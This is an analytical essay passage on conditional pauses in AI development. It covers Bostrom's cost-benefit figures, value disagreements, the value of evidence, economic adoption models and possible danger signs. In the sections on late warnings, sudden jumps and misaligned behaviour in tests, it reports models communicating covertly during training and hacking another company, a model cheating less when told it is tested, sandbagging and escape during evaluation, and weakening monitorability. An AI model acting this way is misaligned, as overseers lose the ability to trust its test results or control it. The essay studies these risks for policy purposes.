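
### Replies to Bostrom

In his blog essay *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's 2026 paper. He observes that Bostrom has not withdrawn his earlier view that superintelligence built too soon could well cause human extinction. Bostrom's advice changed because he counted only the interests of people alive today in this paper. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish that analysis first and leaving future generations for later.

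Häggström also argues that the paper misrepresents living people. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. This is a guess, with no survey behind it. Bostrom agrees that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and some of the paper's models give extra years less value as life gets longer. But for lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, the usual rate from health economics only lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. If Häggström is right about the average person, that rate badly understates how cautious people are about gambles of this size. A defender of the model could reply that people have not thought carefully about living for 1,000 years, but Häggström anticipates this answer and calls it paternalism.

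In a related objection, a reader who commented on the paper said that a count of life-years leaves out ordinary people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for relatives. It suggests that concern for children, which is a reason to go more slowly, is roughly canceled out by concern for aging parents, which is a reason to go faster. Bostrom accepted that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis.

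The reply works for relatives who are already alive. But living people also care about future grandchildren and about humanity continuing, and the reply doesn't cover these. If humanity's survival matters as much to someone as 1,400 more years of their own life, their break-even risk for the ten-year pause would be about 11% instead of 21%.

Both economists' methods and Bostrom's simplest model treat a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people feel these are different, and that this could justify accepting less risk.

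Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When the reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom answered that one can analyze a choice without deciding who should make it, as a doctor might explain the risks of surgery to a patient who has the final say. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but it doesn't answer the demand for consent. A break-even risk doesn't account for consent either, since someone might accept a 10% risk that the public had voted for and reject a 1% risk that a company had chosen on its own.

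### A dispute over values in numbers

We can now change the value of the pause in the example, keeping safe progress at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose a longtermist values the pause at 99. This party loses almost nothing from the delay itself, and the missing point mainly represents danger that would remain afterward. Suppose a party with a person-affecting view values the pause at 60, about what Bostrom's life expectancies give for a 21-year pause. The break-even risk is then 1% for the longtermist and 40% for the party with the person-affecting view.

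The test again has an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. The conditional rule is worth 79.2 to the longtermist if AI is dangerous and 99.9 if it is safe. To the person-affecting party, it is worth 48 and 96. The rule is the best of the three policies for the longtermist only if the estimated probability that AI is dangerous is between about 0.13% and 4.3%. For the person-affecting party, it is best only between about 7.7% and 75%. These ranges don't overlap, so no shared estimate could make the rule both parties' first choice.

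Suppose the longtermist and the person-affecting party both put the risk at 10%. The longtermist ranks an immediate pause first (99), the rule second (97.8) and going ahead last (90). The person-affecting party ranks the rule first (91.2), going ahead second (90) and a pause last (60).

If the danger sign appears, the shared risk estimate of the person-affecting party and the longtermist rises to about 47%, and both want to pause. If it doesn't appear, the estimate falls to about 2.4%, which is low enough to satisfy the person-affecting party but still above the longtermist's break-even risk of 1%. The longtermist would therefore want a pause whatever the test showed. They might still accept the rule because it is better than going ahead regardless, but they would have a reason to reopen the argument after a reassuring result.

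Not every dispute over values has this effect. Suppose one party has a break-even risk of 20%, the other 40%, and both put the actual risk at 30%. Without a test, the first would pause and the second would go ahead. But both rank the conditional rule first, at 87.8 and 81.6 respectively.

The general condition is simplest to state in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With this test, a party ranks the rule first if its estimated odds of catastrophe are between one-eighth and 4.5 times its break-even odds. Two parties with the same estimate can therefore both rank the rule first only if their break-even odds differ by a factor of less than 36. Break-even risks of 20% and 40% correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and 2 to 3, which differ by a factor of less than 3. The longtermist's break-even odds are 1 to 99 and the person-affecting party's are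 2 to 3, which differ by a factor of 66, too much for both to rank the rule first.

A dispute over beliefs, or a mild one over values, can therefore make the rule everyone's first choice. But when the parties agree about the risk and their values are as far apart as in this example, at least one of them makes a concession by accepting the rule. Beliefs can also be too far apart for the rule to be everyone's first choice, as they were for the parties at 1% and 70% in the original example. New evidence may bring such estimates closer together, but it doesn't by itself narrow a gap in values. Moral views can also produce much larger gaps than the one in this example. For a ten-year pause that removes all the danger, the break-even risk is one in 100 million in *Astronomical Waste* and about 21% with Bostrom's later figures, so a test would have to be almost perfect to make the rule the first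 choice under both.

A shorter pause or a more accurate test can narrow the gap between the parties. If a one-year pause did as much for safety as a 21-year one, the person-affecting party would value it at about 97, and both parties would rather pause than go ahead if they put the risk at 10%. With a test that has a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, both parties would rank the rule first at the same 10% estimate, even if the pause were worth 99 to one and 60 to the other.

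People can also differ in both values and beliefs. The next table returns to the original test and the long pause.

| Longtermist's estimate | Person-affecting party's estimate | Longtermist's first choice | Person-affecting party's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Pause (99; rule 97.8) | Rule (91.2; go ahead 90) |
| 30% | 5% | Pause (99; rule 93.7) | Go ahead (95; rule 93.6) |
| 2% | 20% | Rule (99.5; pause 99) | Rule (86.4; go ahead 80) |

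When their values differ this much, both parties can rank the rule first only if the longtermist is more optimistic about the risk than the other party. This is unusual in the public debate, where people who stress the long future also tend to stress the danger.

### Evidence about the actual dispute

People who argue about AI often state a probability of catastrophe but seldom say what probability they would accept, and surveys of experts have the same limitation. Jones cites expert estimates of the existential risk from AI that average above 10%, depending on the exact question. At 10%, a party with a break-even risk of 1% should pause and a party with a break-even risk of 20% should go ahead, so we can't infer from the average what the experts want or why they disagree. The average also hides how widely individual forecasters differ. The expert survey cited in *Coordinated Pausing* didn't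 define the level of danger that would justify a pause, so it doesn't show what risk the experts would accept either.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) offers better evidence that caution doesn't require a longtermist view. Based on what people already pay to protect their own lives, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to prevent it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of Jones's model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. This supports spending on safety, which may cost much less than a pause. Still, it suggests that two people who care only about the living could disagree about AI policy mainly because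 one thinks the risk is negligible.

People's estimates of the risk may also depend on their values. Liu and Ditto (2013) argue in *What Dilemma?* that people often resolve a moral conflict by changing what they believe about the consequences. For example, someone who thinks an act is wrong in itself might come to believe that it also doesn't work.

*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes a study of more than 1,500 people's views on the death penalty, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. Participants first judged whether each practice was right or wrong regardless of its consequences, then estimated its harms and benefits. On all four issues, people who thought a practice more immoral also expected it to do more harm and less good.

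That pattern could simply mean that people condemn practices they believe to be harmful. To check, the researchers asked participants for their views on the death penalty before and after they read an essay for or against it. The essays made purely moral arguments and did not mention deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other effect. People who read the essay against the death penalty came to see the punishment as more immoral, and were also more inclined to believe that it failed to prevent crime and led to the execution of innocent people. The essay in favor shifted both moral and factual beliefs the other way.

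So moral arguments can change factual beliefs. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto later proposed in *What is right is right* that this happens in stages: people come to see an issue as a moral one, find factual-sounding justifications for their moral judgment, and then have those beliefs reinforced by others. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, Liu and Ditto thought their findings were a bad sign for compromise on morally charged issues.

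None of these experiments concerned AI, and none measured how far a moral argument would move someone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. But the effect could plausibly arise with AI. Someone who thinks no company has the right to gamble with everyone's lives may be too easily convinced that the risk is high, while someone appalled by the idea of delaying cures may be too easily convinced that it is low.

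If this happens often, it is bad for the conditional rule, because it would raise the risk estimates of people with low break-even risks and lower those of people with high ones. The parties would then match the second row of the last table, where the longtermist at 30% wants to pause, the person-affecting party at 5% wants to go ahead, and neither ranks the rule first. They would also appear to be arguing about the size of the risk, although agreeing on it would not settle their dispute.

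### Asking about the other side's estimate

A mediator can test whether the disagreement is about values or the size of the risk by asking each side which policy it would choose if it accepted the other's estimate.

In the original example, the party that puts the risk at 5% wants to go ahead, and the party that puts it at 40% wants to pause. Each would switch policies if it accepted the other's estimate, so their dispute is about beliefs. The longtermist at 30% and the person-affecting party at 5% also have very different estimates, but their values keep them on opposite sides, since the longtermist would still pause at 5% and the person-affecting party would still go ahead at 30%.

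Sometimes only one party would change its position after accepting the other's estimate. Suppose the longtermist puts the risk at 30%, while the original party puts it at 5% and has a break-even risk of 20%. The original party would want to pause if it accepted the 30% estimate, but the longtermist would still not want to go ahead at 5%. Evidence that the risk is high could therefore end this dispute, but evidence that it is low would have to be very strong to do so.

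Bostrom's 2026 paper criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. They regard catastrophe as almost certain. By Bostrom's own figures, launching superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it only if the risk is below 97.1%, so someone who put the risk at 99% should refuse to launch it immediately, even if the alternative were never. Bostrom also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Much of their dispute with Bostrom is therefore about the size of the risk. Häggström's disagreement with the paper seems to be more about values, since he objects to its advice without accusing Bostrom of underestimating the danger.

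The answers are limited evidence, because people find it hard to reason sincerely from an estimate they consider absurd, and negotiators may exaggerate how firm their positions are. The parties must also be talking about the same catastrophe and the same pause. Someone who says "I would still pause at 5%" may be assuming a six-month pause, while the other party is thinking of 20 years. It therefore helps to ask each party at what risk it would change its mind. A party that names a number has given its break-even risk for the pause it has in mind. A party that says no number would be low enough may be objecting to something other than the risk, such as the lack of public consent, and a more accurate test would not answer that objection.

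If the parties disagree because of their beliefs about the risk, they can focus on the test and the threshold. They may make more progress on a disagreement about values by negotiating the length of the pause, since the person-affecting party loses much less from a shorter one.

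## When is it worth waiting for evidence?

Under a conditional pause, development continues while everyone waits for a test result. Whether waiting makes sense depends on how likely the result is to change someone's decision and on what could go wrong in the meantime.

### What evidence is worth to each party

The *value of information* is how much better a party expects to do by deciding after seeing the evidence than by deciding now. Suppose a perfect test always reveals whether AI is dangerous, and let safe progress again be worth 100, a catastrophe 0 and a pause 80. A party that knows the result will pause if AI is dangerous and go ahead if it is safe. If it puts the risk at *p*, it expects

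80*p* + 100 × (1 − *p*) = 100 − 20*p*.

For the party at 5%, this comes to 99, 4 points more than going ahead immediately. The party at 40% expects 92, 12 more than from pausing. Someone at 20%, the break-even risk, expects 80 from either going ahead or pausing, and would gain 16. The next table adds the imperfect test from the original example, with its 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate.

| Estimated risk | Best choice without evidence | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
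|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Go ahead (99) | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5% | Go ahead (95) | 4 | 1.3 |
| 20% | Either (80) | 16 | 11.2 |
| 40% | Pause (80) | 12 | 4.4 |
| 70% | Pause (80) | 6 | 0 |

Evidence is most valuable to people who are undecided and has no value to people who are certain. It also helps the two parties in different ways. The party at 5% would go ahead without a test, so a perfect test helps it only by preventing a catastrophe, which is unlikely but would lose it 80 points. The party at 40% would pause without a test, so the test helps only by showing that the pause is unnecessary, which is likely but gains it 20 points.

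These values are also the most that each party should pay for the evidence, for example in delayed benefits.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Someone who has seen the evidence can still make the choice they would have made without it, so they can't expect to do worse. If some possible result would change their mind, they expect to do better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

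The theorem assumes that people can look at the evidence without giving anything up or affecting the outcome. It also assumes that they can put a single number on each probability. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs, under several plausible accounts of how they should decide. The theorem may therefore offer little guidance to someone who will only say that the risk from AI is between 10% and 90%.

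A binding rule also differs from free evidence because people can't ignore the result. Someone at 70% would pause whatever the imperfect test showed, so seeing the result would do them no harm. But promising to go ahead if the sign didn't appear would leave them 5.8 points worse off.

### Choices that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions in which one option is irreversible and better information is coming. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. The government therefore has a reason to wait, even if it is indifferent to risk.

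The same reasoning applies to someone who puts the risk from AI at 20%, for whom going ahead and pausing look equally good today. If a launch is irreversible and the imperfect test will be ready next year, this person should wait, provided that waiting loses less than 11.2 points.

With AI, waiting also does irreversible harm, since some people will die before the benefits arrive. A larger difficulty is that waiting may not produce the evidence. A government can study a valley without flooding it, but much of the evidence about advanced AI comes from building more capable systems and watching what they do. If building them can cause the catastrophe, gathering evidence is no longer harmless and Good's theorem doesn't apply.

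Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both ways of learning into one model. Society can learn by scaling up the technology, which is irreversible, or by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. The company in charge may gain more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffer less if it turns out badly. It may also know things the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in.

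The cap follows the pace the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology. A company that has seen something worrying may go more slowly, and the regulator has no reason to object, because going slowly preserves the option of stopping. A conditional pause is a cruder version of this policy, because in the model the speed limit applies from the first day.

### What economic models of AI adoption conclude

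In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to return to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster ever happening starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, that chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

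The best plan in this example is very slow. Under it, the new technology reaches every sector after about 40 years if it raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and after almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The more powerful technology should spread more slowly because a disaster would do more damage, and because a short delay matters less when the long-run gains are larger. The paper's formula implies that the first sectors should adopt the weaker technology after about 18 years and the stronger one after about nine.

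These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. One is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting for the first few years gives up almost no benefit. Another is that evidence arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think the second assumption is reasonable because people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread, but they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning.

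*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms by using the technology. The more widely they adopt it in the first period, the more likely they are to notice that it is harmful before the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 each year and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage of 4 each year. Without any chance to learn, adoption would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm, *h*, was below 25%. Now suppose that a year of full adoption always reveals any harm, and that society can then stop. The first year is worth 1 − 4*h* on average. The second is worth 1 − *h*, because people continue only if the technology is harmless. The total is 2 − 5*h*, so adoption is worthwhile if *h* is below 40%. Someone who puts the probability of harm at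 30% should therefore try the technology to find out whether it is harmful.

Irreversible adoption weakens this argument but doesn't eliminate it. With the same numbers, someone at 20% should start at about two-thirds of full adoption, and someone at 27%, who would otherwise refuse, should start at about 45%. The next table shows how the chance to learn changes the best amount of early adoption in Gans's model.

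| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI widely | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| By studying AI in laboratories | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists make no change |

Whether learning is a reason for speed or for delay therefore depends on where the evidence comes from and whether people can act on it. Neither model describes extinction well. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy continues after the disaster. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and respond to. Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone, so learning by doing works for that danger only if weaker systems cause smaller problems first.

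### Is a later pause more useful?

There are reasons to wait besides finding out whether AI is dangerous. The anonymous researcher in the 2023 debate argued that a later pause may do more good because researchers can study stronger models. The researcher added that it might last longer, since clearer evidence of danger would increase the political will to continue it.

Amodei similarly thinks that pausing made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn how to control advanced AI was, he says, like trying to understand human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By September 2026 he considered current models a rich source of insight into how AI goes wrong. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached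 critical levels of capability.

Other people who favor conditional rules agree in hindsight that a global pause in 2023 would have held back a lot of useful safety research and barely reduced catastrophic risk. Some advocates of earlier action reply that even a short pause would have made later ones easier to arrange. Bostrom worries that people might instead conclude that an early pause had been pointless, and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Nobody has tested either prediction.

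Next year's models will usually be more informative than this year's, so the argument from better models, taken alone, would always favor delaying a pause. Someone who uses the argument has to explain why a certain level of capability is high enough, as Amodei does when he describes what current models can do.

Bostrom works out the timing in more detail, counting only the interests of people alive today. He divides the future into two phases. In the first, researchers don't yet have a system capable enough to be superintelligent, so they can study only its weaker predecessors. In the second, they have the system and can examine it before deploying it fully. He assumes that safety research in the second phase goes very quickly for a few weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, and at a more ordinary rate for several years, after which it becomes very slow.

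Under these assumptions, the best pause usually begins once the system exists and lasts for months or a few years. It covers the period of rapid progress and ends before too many people have died waiting. It can even be worth building the system faster so that the pause can start sooner. In one scenario, building the system would normally take five years, but for one level of initial risk the best plan is to deploy it after only 1.3 years.

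Bostrom also considers what happens if developers don't know how dangerous the finished system is. At first, the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test. Ignoring any improvement in the system itself, one pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. But these tests can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time.

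With such tests, the best launch date depends on the results. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. This supports the basic idea of a conditional rule, although here developers need good test results before they launch. They may build the system without any test, but they hold it back from full deployment while they study it.

The plan depends on researchers learning much faster once they have the finished system, and on their being able to study it safely. The second condition holds in these models because the AI catastrophe happens only at launch.

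In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a pause does the most good if AI can also cause a catastrophe during development. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work. Its figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which puts the probability of catastrophe over this period at 75% if developers go at full speed.

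Developers may stop once, for 12 months, and move their research computing power into safety work. What they learn reduces the danger from every later model, so an earlier pause makes more models safer. The existing model stays in use during the pause and could still cause a catastrophe, which also favors pausing early, while the model is weak. But research on stronger models may be more productive, and lessons from weak models may not apply to them.

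| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Risk left if the pause starts at once | Risk left if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger AI models make research more productive *and* much of the early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, the best time to pause is about halfway through, and pausing then rather than immediately lowers the risk by only about three percentage points. Waiting too long is much worse. In the basic version of the model, a short pause for safety research raises the total risk if it begins after month 16.7, because keeping the existing AI running is so dangerous by then.

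Gan describes these numbers as the consequences of one group's judgments, not as estimates. The model also begins when AI can already automate software engineering, so it doesn't show that 2023 would have been a good time to pause. It does count against waiting until the last possible moment, even for someone who accepts that stronger AI systems are more useful to study.

### Warnings that come too late

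The original example assumed that the test result arrives before any catastrophe can happen. An incident in 2026 shows how that assumption can fail. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training. The company found out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test. Amodei notes that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks more capable models with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage.

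Suppose the danger sign still appears in 80% of dangerous cases, but half the time it appears too late to prevent the catastrophe. The useful hit rate is then 40%. If AI is dangerous, the rule is worth 40% × 80 = 32 instead of 64. If AI is safe, it is still worth 98. For the party at 40%, the rule is worth

40% × 32 + 60% × 98 = 71.6,

which is less than the 80 from pausing immediately. For the party at 5% it is worth 94.7, slightly less than the 95 from going ahead. Both parties abandon the rule, and they are back to wanting opposite policies.

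The rule still suits people who are less sure what to do. Someone whose estimate is 20% values it at 84.8, compared with 80 for either alternative. But it is now the best policy only for estimates between about 6% and 27%, instead of between 3% and 53%.

The party that fears AI more prefers the rule to an immediate pause only if fewer than about 17% of warnings come too late, while the less fearful party, at 5%, can accept up to about 41%. The same limits apply if warnings come on time but building and testing a dangerous system sometimes causes the catastrophe before the test result is known.

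A more useful later pause could make up for some late warnings, but not if half of them are late. Suppose that access to stronger models raises the value of a later pause from 80 to 90. If every warning comes on time, the rule is then worth 88.2 to the party at 40%, which could tolerate about 28% of warnings coming late. If half come late, that party would value the rule at only 76 even if the later pause were worth 100, as good as safe progress, and would still rather pause immediately.

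If that party can't get an immediate pause, it will still prefer the rule to letting developers go ahead. But the party at 5% now loses by agreeing to the rule, so it would need another reason to offer it.

### Sudden jumps and rapid catch-up

Warnings are more likely to come late if AI improves in sudden jumps. A critic who replied to the anonymous researcher in 2023 expected something like this, because humans can do so much more than chimpanzees despite a comparatively small difference in brain size. The critic suspected that a modest increase in computing power might take AI across a similar gap. An AI that was a great general assistant might be only a small step from one that could run a company. The world could therefore look fairly normal until shortly before AI became too capable to control.

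The researcher answered that a conditional pause fails in this way only if a model escapes during training or testing, or deliberately does badly on the tests. The researcher thought both were extremely difficult, and that there was a negligible chance a model could do either before it reached the cautious trigger of ten self-copying tasks. That trigger would therefore leave a comfortable safety margin.

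The attack on Hugging Face doesn't refute this, because the researcher was describing much weaker models. But it shows that testing stronger models can harm people outside the lab, which makes a wide margin more important.

A safety margin also causes more false alarms, because it makes the trigger more sensitive. Suppose it restores the useful hit rate to 80% but raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%. The party that puts the risk at 40% values the rule at 82 and accepts it. The party that puts the risk at 5% values it at 92.5 and refuses, since it could get 95 by going ahead. Both parties would accept the rule only if the false-alarm rate stayed below about 17%.

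The critic asked how we can be sure that existing models haven't already reached the trigger if the margin must allow for sudden jumps. Someone who expects sudden jumps may see an immediate pause as a conditional pause with the largest possible margin. The two sides would then have to agree on how suddenly AI improves before they could agree on a trigger.

Other developers may also catch up during a pause. If a rule stops the largest training runs, a rival with better methods might reach the same capability with less computing power. The researcher proposed continuing to test the strongest models throughout the pause and tightening the limits when necessary. If people found ways to make a released model more dangerous, its developer would have to withdraw it. Developers therefore couldn't publish the weights of models they might need to withdraw, because nobody can withdraw a file that the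 public has already downloaded. The researcher also pointed out that improving methods would be a problem for an unconditional pause too.

Gan's scenario illustrates how much an overhang could speed up progress after a pause. In it, available computing power quadruples in a year, and four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. If developers stopped for the first 12 months and then returned to spending half of their computing power on more capable AI, they would make 18 months' worth of progress in about 11 months. The pause would delay that progress by only about five months, and developers would have less time to notice problems along the way. Bostrom describes a more extreme possibility, in which a pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware and no government can control it.

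The restart condition can reduce this danger by limiting how fast developers advance after the pause. If they used one-eighth of their computing power for capability research instead of half, they would follow the original 18-month path exactly one year late. They could use the remaining seven-eighths for safety research and serving customers.

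## What could count as a danger sign?

The numerical example treats the danger sign as a single test with a known hit rate. Anyone who writes a real rule must choose what to look for, and there are four main candidates. Testers can check whether a model can do something dangerous, or whether it behaves as its developers intended. Investigators can examine incidents in which AI systems acted against real people. Analysts can measure how much AI research AI systems now do, which could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors.

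Nobody has settled which danger signs should count. *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project of the US nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, describes broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a serious security risk, but "no consensus on what signals should trigger" closer monitoring or a pause.

### Dangerous capabilities

By late 2024 the leading AI companies had published lists of dangerous capabilities, but had explained little about how they chose them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) offered the first detailed list with reasons. A capability qualified if it might emerge fairly soon, would be hard to protect against, and was something testers could design a definite test for. It also had to pose a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion, or at least a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion.

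| Capability | Level that counts | Damage Karnofsky thought plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advises a college-educated novice as well as a human expert could, with a substantial chance of success | Trillions of dollars |
| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Raises several middling state programs to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | More than a natural pandemic |
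| General cyber operations | Raises a middling state program to the level of the best intelligence services | Hard to estimate |
| Finding software flaws | Dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable new flaws | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Persuasion | Dramatically increases the number of minds changed per dollar | Hard to estimate |
| AI research | Does all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022–2024 | Speculative, but possibly extinction |

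A danger sign defined with a word such as "dramatically" needs a number before it can trigger anything. Karnofsky generally gives example figures, which developers could adjust to the risk they are willing to accept.

Testing for these levels directly is slow and sometimes impossible, because nobody can ask volunteers to make and release a pathogen. So developers use easier tests, such as written questions about weapons. A model that fails an easy test almost certainly lacks the full ability, but a model that passes may still be far from having it. Once models pass, these tests no longer show whether they have the ability.

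Karnofsky's solution is the "limit eval", the hardest test that someone could run in practice. In a limit eval for weapons, novices advised by an AI model might attempt a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model helped them succeed, it might still be less useful to a terrorist, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky therefore thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that the model could help someone make the weapon.

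Models have been outgrowing the hard tests too. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built a set of research tasks that take skilled people eight hours. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk from early 2025, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), said that models already did about as well as those people did in their first two hours. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, METR could say only that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could work for "at least" 16 hours. This was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

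A result of "at least 16 hours" is a problem for a rule with a higher threshold, such as 40 hours, because the model might already have passed it. A model at exactly 16 hours would be a little more than five months from that threshold if the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling about every four months, as Anthropic says it has been.

Since Karnofsky's list appeared, much of the discussion has moved to its last item, AI that can automate AI research. Painter explains that once AI can do this, a developer can no longer say with confidence what its next models won't be able to do, and so can't rule out the other dangers on the list. Painter also expected that hard tests would become so difficult to make that triggers might have to depend on incident reports or measures of how people use AI.

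### Danger or benefit?

The usual argument for a conditional rule is that people who doubt the dangers shouldn't object to it, because they don't expect it to take effect. Painter applies this argument to rules triggered by an AI's capabilities.

A rule that pauses AI once it reaches a certain level of capability is easy to accept for somewho doubts that AI will get that far. But many people who want AI quickly want it because they expect it to become extremely capable. For them, the rule could stop development just as the benefits they had waited for arrived.

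Software security shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a danger sign. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a security project. This looks like the dramatic acceleration that Karnofsky described. But developers can fix flaws once they know about them, and Karnofsky had acknowledged that developers might be the main users of such a model. Anthropic reports that defenders are now limited by how fast they can patch flaws, not by how fast they can find them. The same result can therefore support the case for speed, because people will fix some of the flaws, or the case for caution, because attackers could find others first.

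The ambiguity is greatest for the ability to automate AI research. Karnofsky writes that this could bring "extreme risks as well as extreme benefits". The computer scientist Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. The two sides could therefore agree that the capability had appeared without learning much about whether it was dangerous.

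Suppose AI research becomes largely automatic in 95% of the cases in which AI is dangerous and in 90% of the cases in which it is safe. Seeing this happen would raise the optimistic party's estimate of the risk from 5% to only 5.3%, and the cautious party's from 40% to about 41%. Both parties would refuse a rule that paused development at that point. The rule would be worth 81.7 to the party at 5%, which could get 95 by going ahead, and 79.6 to the party at 40%, which could get 80 by pausing immediately.

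Karnofsky's if-then commitments reduce this problem because they require a pause only if the protections aren't ready. Protections against weapons advice don't affect most other uses of the model, so an optimist gives up little. For automated research, Karnofsky wants a plan for preventing or detecting attempts by AI systems to gain power against their developers' wishes, ideally one that a wide range of researchers accept. Researchers need to know how the models behave to judge whether such a plan is working.

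### Misaligned behavior in tests

Bad behavior is a less ambiguous danger sign than capability, because hardly anyone wants a model that lies, cheats or ignores its instructions. The two sides can still disagree about how much it matters. Optimists may expect better training to fix the problem, while pessimists may suspect that training will only hide it.

Developers publish many of their behavioral results in a *system card*, a document describing how they tested a new model. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of whether the model "internally treats the situation as a test" and lets this affect a substantive choice. A judge scored transcripts from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test was linked to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports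 that 43% of the model's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

A model isn't misbehaving when it suspects a test. Anthropic's principles for Claude allow such suspicion and ask the model to act the same way whether or not it is being tested. But if a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. As cheema points out, the system card gives almost no estimate of how much this suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

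There are signs that AI systems can behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, presented as very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when told that it was being tested. Its predecessor's behavior hardly changed. More broadly, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

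Test awareness weakens good results as evidence much more than bad ones. Suppose it halves both rates in the original example, so that the sign appears in 40% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. The sign is then as strong as before when it appears. But when it doesn't, the party that initially put the risk at 40% lowers its estimate only to about 30%, compared with 13% in the original test. That is above its break-even risk of 20%, so it would still want to pause after a clean result.

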